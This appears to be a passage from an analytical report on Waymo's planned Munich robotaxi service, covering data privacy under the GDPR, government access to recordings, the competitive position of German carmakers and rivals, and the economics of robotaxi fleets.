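The 13 kinds of data don't include camera images or what the software detected and predicted, which is the most important omission for the cyclist. The data can show that the car was travelling at 28 kilometres per hour and braked late, but they may not show whether the software failed to detect her or detected her and predicted that she would stop. To find out, she would need Waymo's recordings and internal logs, which a court could order the company to disclose under the new product liability law.

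### What the outside cameras record

On city streets, Waymo's outside cameras inevitably record faces, number plates, shop entrances and the windows of people's homes. Waymo uses its sensor data for driving and mapping, and to develop and test its system. Privacy rules therefore already matter during the mapping phase.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data only with a legal basis. Kleemann and Arzt (2023) discuss four possible ones for vehicle data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation and the company's legitimate interests. A passer-by has neither agreed to the recording nor signed a contract with Waymo. The duty to store data under section 1g covers only the 13 kinds of data listed there, so it doesn't justify the camera images.

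That leaves legitimate interests as the most plausible basis. Waymo can rely on it only if it needs the recordings for its purpose and people's right to privacy doesn't outweigh that need. The case is strong for images that the car uses briefly to avoid a pedestrian, but weaker for images that Waymo keeps for years to train its software, especially if it could blur the faces first. Waymo promises on its Munich page to comply fully with the GDPR, but the page doesn't state the legal basis or how long the company keeps the images.

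In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that constantly recording the road with a dashboard camera, without any particular reason, violated data protection law, but it allowed the footage as evidence in a dispute over an accident. Waymo has a better reason to record than a driver who only wants evidence, because its cars can't drive without cameras, but this doesn't settle how long it may keep the recordings.

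In 2022 Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner fined Volkswagen €1.1 million because a test car had filmed traffic without signs telling people about the cameras. Volkswagen also had no proper contract with the company that carried out the drives and had not assessed the privacy risks in advance. The commissioner didn't object to the research itself, which suggests that Waymo can lawfully film streets for testing if it tells people about the cameras and completes the required paperwork.

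### How a passer-by can use their rights

The Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht (BayLDA) in Ansbach supervises how private companies in Bavaria handle personal data. If Waymo makes its decisions about European data at an office in another EU country, that country's authority may take the lead. A person in Munich could still complain to the BayLDA.

Someone who has walked past a Waymo can ask whether the company has personal data about them, request a copy, object to the data's use and, in some cases, demand its deletion. Waymo has an online portal where German residents can make these requests about its outside cameras. Visitors from other countries have the same rights under the GDPR, even if the portal isn't meant for them. Waymo normally has one month to answer, with up to two more for complicated cases.

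Waymo doesn't use facial recognition, so finding one person in the recordings is difficult. A request should give the date, time, street and direction of travel, and describe the person's clothes or bicycle. If Waymo still can't identify the person, it may be unable to provide a copy. It also has to protect the privacy of other people in the recordings.

An injured cyclist who needs the recording for a legal claim can ask Waymo to keep it, even if the company would otherwise delete it. Her lawyer should send this request as soon as possible, and she should be careful not to ask for deletion.

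### Police, Google and the US government

Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify people, and doesn't sell personal information from its cars' sensors or use it for advertising. These promises are clear enough for a regulator to check. However, the English version of Waymo's privacy statement mentions ordinary advertising trackers on its websites and apps, a passage the German version leaves out.

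Waymo also says that it doesn't share the road data with third parties. This can't be true in every case, because on the same page the company says it will comply with valid requests from law enforcement. In the English version, it says it "may challenge" requests that are too broad. Its commitment is firmer in the German version, where it promises to examine each request carefully and object to any it considers disproportionate or unenforceable.

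After a serious crash, police access to the recordings is easy to justify. Investigators may need the video to decide whether someone committed a crime, and the cyclist's lawyer can usually ask to see the file. The bigger worry is that cars that film the city day and night could become a convenient source of footage for unrelated investigations. A prosecutor could ask for every recording of a street on the evening of a demonstration, and the police could then search the video for faces without Waymo's help. Keeping less footage would limit what Waymo can be made to hand over.

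Waymo also addresses whether it can guarantee that neither Google nor US government authorities will have access to data from German roads. It replies that it is a separate company within Alphabet with its own data infrastructure. It will not share personal information for Google to use, except:

- with the person's consent;
- in connection with services for Waymo;
- "as otherwise disclosed to you".

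The second exception could cover ordinary cloud storage, in which case the GDPR would require Google to follow Waymo's instructions on how to use the data. The third is much vaguer and could let Waymo share data for new purposes after changing its privacy policy, which few passers-by will read. The GDPR would still require a legal basis for the new purpose.

The answer doesn't mention US authorities, probably because Waymo can't honestly give a guarantee about them. As an American company, it has to comply with valid orders from American courts, which can extend to records it controls abroad. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets American authorities demand data from communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, even if the servers are in another country. It is less clear whether Waymo counts as such a provider, but a company that stores data for it might.

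The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and a foreign court order doesn't by itself entitle a company to make them. Waymo could therefore face an American order that conflicts with European law. Keeping the data on a server in Germany would only partly help if staff in California could still open the files. Deleting or blurring the images early would give stronger protection, as would encrypting them with keys held only by a company outside American control.

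Waymo could answer much of the original question by telling people in Munich where it stores the recordings, who can open them and when it deletes them. It could also publish how many requests it receives from German and American authorities each year, and how often it hands over video.

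## What an American operator means for the German car industry

German carmakers are far behind Waymo in robotaxis. No German company carries the public without a person at the wheel yet, and BMW, which has its headquarters in Munich, isn't trying to. The gap is much smaller in the driver-assistance systems that private buyers pay for. Waymo's arrival could still help Munich as a place to develop driverless cars, but the company has only promised to run a fleet there.

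### Have German carmakers fallen behind?

Herger made the claim in its strongest form in a blog post, *Waymo in Munich: A Stinging Blow to German Automakers* (2026). He starts with the German part of the American company's history. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving project from 2009, comes from Solingen. In 2005 his Stanford University team won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars, in a converted Volkswagen Touareg called Stanley, which Herger mistakenly calls a Passat.

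Andreas Herrmann, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, was a little milder in an interview with AUTO BILD, whose headline quoted him as saying "fast abgehängt" (almost left behind). His university's mobility institute produced its robotaxi report (University of St. Gallen, 2026) with Mobileye, which supplies Volkswagen's robotaxi project.

In May 2026, less than four months before Waymo announced its Munich service, the car designer Gert Hildebrand blamed German habits more than German engineering when he spoke to the Bavarian parliament. According to the transcript, Bayerischer Landtag's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), he said the country suffers from "Pilotitis", meaning that it runs a pilot project, evaluates it and stops. His example was the driverless bus in Bad Birnbach, which ended automated operation in late 2024. He warned that without more courage, people would see Waymo taxis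 in Munich within five years instead of local ones.

The numbers support these critics on robotaxis. Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week, while Volkswagen's Moia carries selected residents of Hamburg with a safety driver on board. But most German carmakers earn their money selling cars that people drive themselves, and the comparison looks different in that business. BMW's newest assistance system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and its certification allows BMW to offer it in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Maik Böres, who works on policy for BMW, told the Landtag that its cars had covered 180 million kilometres with such Level 2 systems. A person was responsible for the driving throughout, so those kilometres are weak evidence of whether BMW could run a car without one.

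The carmakers have also cut back on automation they already offered. With Level 3 systems, the driver may read emails until the car signals them to take over. Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3 on motorways from 2021 at up to 95 km/h, and BMW from 2024 at up to 60 km/h. By February 2026 Mercedes had paused its system and BMW was reportedly about to drop its own from the 7 Series. Böres nevertheless told the Landtag in May that BMW offered Level 3, perhaps because the older version of the 7 Series was still on sale.

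Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Mercedes wants to make an S-Class ready for Level 4 robotaxi service, which would avoid the awkward moment when a Level 3 car hands control back to its driver.

### BMW's reasons for staying with private cars

The Abendzeitung reported that BMW wants to concentrate on private cars, while Dudenhöffer suspects less flattering reasons for this choice. Outsiders can't easily test his suspicion, but BMW's decisions about Level 3 show that cost and demand matter a great deal to the company.

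The Level 3 system cost buyers €6,000 and needed expensive lidar, yet it worked only in slow motorway traffic. electrive expected the Level 2 system replacing it to cost about €1,450. Böres said demand for higher automation is weaker in Germany and Europe than in Asia or the United States, partly because of regulation. On these figures, dropping Level 3 was reasonable.

Sensors that are too expensive for a BMW 7 Series can still make sense in a robotaxi. A private car that covers 12,000 kilometres a year spreads the cost of a €6,000 system over 60,000 kilometres in five years, or 10 cents per kilometre. A robotaxi that covers 200 kilometres a day drives 365,000 kilometres in the same time, so the same system costs less than 2 cents per kilometre. Unlike the private car, the robotaxi also saves a driver's wage.

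BMW was once interested in this business. In 2019 the company demonstrated an empty 7 Series that a customer could summon with a smartphone app, as Ederer described in a BMW press release. BMW and Mercedes also jointly owned the taxi app FreeNow until they sold it to the American company Lyft in 2025. BMW's concentration on private cars therefore looks more like a retreat than a long-standing plan, which gives Dudenhöffer's suspicion some support.

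BMW may return to driverless cars. Autoflotte (2026) reports that the company officially concentrates on individual functions such as automated parking, but is also aiming for autonomous driving internally and doesn't want to boast about it too early. BMW expert Schubert told CarExpert that the company is open to selling private Level 4 cars, which could take someone home from a bar, for example, but believes they are a long way off. If BMW waits until private buyers want such a car, it will have much less driverless experience than Waymo. It could then buy the software from another company, as Mercedes already does for driver assistance from Momenta in China and Nvidia in the United States.

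### Different businesses behind similar cars

Waymo develops the driving system, chooses the cars and offers rides under its own name. Other companies build the cars and may look after the fleet, but Waymo decides when its software is ready and where the service operates. It also has to fund all of this before it collects any fares. Most of its rivals in Germany divide the work among partners, each of which earns money from a different part of the business.

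| Company | Driving technology | Business | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its own | Sells rides | Cars in Munich with people at the wheel; public service planned for late 2027 |
| Uber with Autobrains and Nvidia | Autobrains software on Nvidia's computing and sensor platform | Uber brings the passengers, its partners the technology | Announced for Munich in June 2026; no launch date |
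| Uber with Momenta | Momenta | Uber brings the passengers, Momenta the technology | Test permit announced in August; Munich tests planned before the end of 2026 |
| Volkswagen's Moia | Mobileye | Aims to sell a complete system to transport companies and fleets | Pilot rides in Hamburg since July, with safety drivers |
| Holon | Purpose-built driverless shuttle | Small bus suited to shared transport | National test permit since the end of 2025 |

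Uber no longer develops driving systems itself. It connects other companies' vehicles to its existing app, Müller writes in *Uber to begin testing autonomous robotaxis in Munich*. Autobrains, an Israeli company, uses several specialised AI programs for driving, each assessing particular traffic situations, because it thinks a single large model can't handle them all. Nvidia supplies DRIVE Hyperion, a set of computers and sensors for Level 4 cars.

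Uber's approach to robotaxis in Munich could suit German carmakers very well. According to All About Industries' *Uber Launches Robotaxi Test in Munich With Autobrains*, Uber says the system fits easily into production cars from Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen, without the expensive custom vehicles that Waymo uses. However, the partners had not named a manufacturer, a fleet size or a date for the first passengers, so the four brands are only possible customers. Fitting the system to an ordinary model may also be harder than Uber suggests, because a driverless car needs backup brakes and steering.

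Momenta, a Chinese company, has a similar role in Uber's other Munich project. Secret München reports that the tests will take place in a limited area and always with a driver who can intervene. Since Momenta also supplies Mercedes in China, it is both a supplier to the German industry and a competitor.

Volkswagen is the German carmaker with the most at stake. It builds the ID. Buzz AD van, and Holzer reports that Moia plans to offer a finished product to public transport companies and other fleet operators. Moia would bring more of the business to Germany than Waymo would, but its system isn't purely European because the driving technology comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company.

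Besides Hamburg, Volkswagen is testing the vans in Berlin and Munich, according to TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026). Hildebrand says the Munich vans are part of MINGA, a public transport project that also includes automated buses. Waymo's most direct German rival is thus already in the city, though with a different kind of customer.

As Hetzner reported in 2025, Volkswagen believes robotaxis are "not a winner take all market". That is plausible, since Uber, Bolt and FreeNow already share the Munich market. But the home market for Volkswagen's approach is small. The transport companies of Berlin, Hamburg and Munich together want about 2,000 driverless vehicles by 2035, less than half as many as Waymo already runs in the United States. This helps explain why Volkswagen also plans to put thousands of vans on American streets with Uber.

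Holon, a subsidiary of the German supplier Benteler, is the least like Waymo. Its vehicle has bucket seats and standing room, and Holzer compares the interior to a miniature tram or city bus. Holon competes with Waymo for public attention and perhaps for engineers, but hardly for passengers who want a car to themselves.

### Who can claim to be first

Zagreb already has a bookable self-driving service, so Munich can't be the first city in the EU to get one. The City of Munich left Zagreb out when it wrote that Munich would be only the second European city with commercial robotaxis, alongside London. London is a doubtful example, because Wayve's cars there still had people at the wheel in September. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Autonome Autos* lists Waymo and Apollo Go, owned by China's Baidu, as the other two groups planning London trials in 2026.

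Waymo could still open the first service in Germany with nobody in the driver's seat. It would have to beat Volkswagen, which expects approval for driverless operation in Hamburg by 2027.

### What a robotaxi costs and whether it makes money

There is little public evidence on either question. TÜV NORD reports that Waymo's newest driving system is cheaper than the previous one, but gives no price. Müller says that driverless fleets have high costs and that it is still unclear whether Uber's Munich project will be economically viable. The position paper *Finanzierung autonomer Mobilität* asks the German government to pay most of the extra price of a driverless vehicle, which implies that its backers don't expect the price difference to disappear soon.

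Waymo is large but not known to be profitable. At an assumed $20 per ride, 500,000 rides a week bring in about $520 million a year. The $16 billion that Waymo raised in 2026 equals about 30 years of revenue at that rate, so investors are evidently counting on enormous growth and later profits. Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's profit or loss separately, but the group of young businesses that includes Waymo has lost money for years.

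A robotaxi in Munich would earn roughly €98,000 a year after 19% VAT if it gave 16 rides a day, as in the United States, at €20 each. The costs below are assumptions, except for the number of workers, which is based on the earlier estimate of 44 for a fleet of 100 cars.

| Yearly cost per car | Amount |
|---|---|
| Car and sensors, €150,000 over five years | €30,000 |
| Staff, 0.44 workers at €60,000 | €26,000 |
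| Electricity, insurance, repairs and depot | €25,000 |
| Total | €81,000 |

That leaves about €17,000 per car, or €1.7 million for a fleet of 100. Waymo would have to pay for mapping, approvals, local management and a share of its software development out of this, so a fleet of that size would almost certainly lose money overall. A car that costs €50,000 less would add €10,000 a year to the surplus per car. Lowering the fare by €5 would reduce that surplus by about €25,000 and turn it into a loss. Cheap rides would therefore require much busier cars or much lower costs.

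The same problem is worse in the countryside, where there are fewer passengers and longer empty trips. Thomas Drewes of DB Regio, the regional transport arm of Deutsche Bahn, told the Landtag hearing that private robotaxi companies wouldn't come to rural areas because they couldn't earn enough there. DB Regio has an interest in this argument because it would like to run such services itself with public money, but the conditions in rural areas do support it.

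### What stays in Germany

An American company that owns the service can still spend a lot of money in Germany, because somebody has to clean, charge and repair the cars nearby. Herger (2026) reports in *Is Waymo Planning to Use the BMW G61 as a Robotaxi* that Waymo already has a depot in Aschheim, just outside Munich, with more than 30 Jaguar I-Paces.

| | Documented | Promised or unknown |
|---|---|---|
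| Depots and maintenance | A depot in Aschheim | Investment in local fleet operations, with no amount |
| Jobs | Transdev advertised for a manager in Munich | "High-skilled jobs", with no number |
| Suppliers | A partnership with Allianz Partners | Orders for German vehicles or parts |
| Research | Allianz may publish crash research with Waymo | Development work in Munich |
| Tax | A registered German subsidiary | How much profit it will report in Germany |

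The choice of supplier is the sore point for the German car industry, because none of the three vehicles Waymo might use in Munich comes from a German brand. newmobility.news describes a hypothetical Chinese-built Zeekr with American AI pulling up outside BMW's headquarters. Bernhard Kremer, who made a video of the Aschheim depot, noticed a BMW estate among the Jaguars, and Herger wondered in his post whether Waymo might turn the model into a robotaxi. One car in a depot is very weak evidence for that, and Waymo has announced no such plan. German suppliers may make parts for the other brands' cars, but those orders wouldn't depend on Waymo choosing Munich.

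Even an order from Waymo might not satisfy Hildebrand, who warned the Landtag that Bavaria could end up only supplying the hardware for American software. Building thousands of robotaxis would keep a factory busy, but Waymo would control the software and could switch to another manufacturer. It designed its newest system to work in different vehicles, which strengthens its position in price negotiations.

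The effect on German tax revenue is harder to predict. The VAT on a €20 ride is about €3.20, and it goes to Germany whoever owns the company, though many of these passengers would otherwise have paid VAT on a taxi or hire car. Tax on profits is less certain, because the German subsidiary will probably pay its American parent a fee for using the Waymo Driver, and a higher fee leaves less profit to tax in Germany. Tax law requires the fee to be one that two independent companies would agree on, but there are few comparable deals to measure it against. Germany's local business tax goes to the municipalities where a company's employees work, so Aschheim could receive some of the money that people expect Munich to get.

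The argument that Waymo strengthens Munich as a development centre rests mainly on the other companies and researchers in the city. Uber chose Munich for both of its German projects, citing the city's carmakers and engineering tradition. The Technical University of Munich runs a large mobility research cluster, MCube, and is helping to build a national mobility centre in the city. Bitkom called Waymo's plan a strong signal for Germany as a place for mobility and technology. Several robotaxi companies in one place could attract engineers, give local start-ups customers and teach Bavarian officials how to approve such vehicles.

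For now, these companies are coming to Munich to test and run cars, which they can do while their programmers stay in California, Israel or China. Job advertisements for people to write driving software would be a good early sign of a change. A Waymo office that hired them would do more for Munich as a development centre than another hundred cars in Aschheim.

Hildebrand wants Bavaria to use its bargaining power instead of waiting. He would require every company that drives autonomously there, including Tesla, Google and BMW, to put anonymous safety data, for example on black ice and obstacles, into a shared pool for start-ups and local authorities. He also wants public incentives for at least 500 driverless vehicles operating at once in a city such as Munich or Nuremberg. The data pool would cost little and could make roads safer, but it wouldn't give a start-up a system that can drive.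 The large fleet would give a German company the experience it lacks, but only if one has a vehicle ready. If none does, the quickest way to put 500 driverless cars on Bavaria's streets might be to invite Waymo to expand its fleet there.
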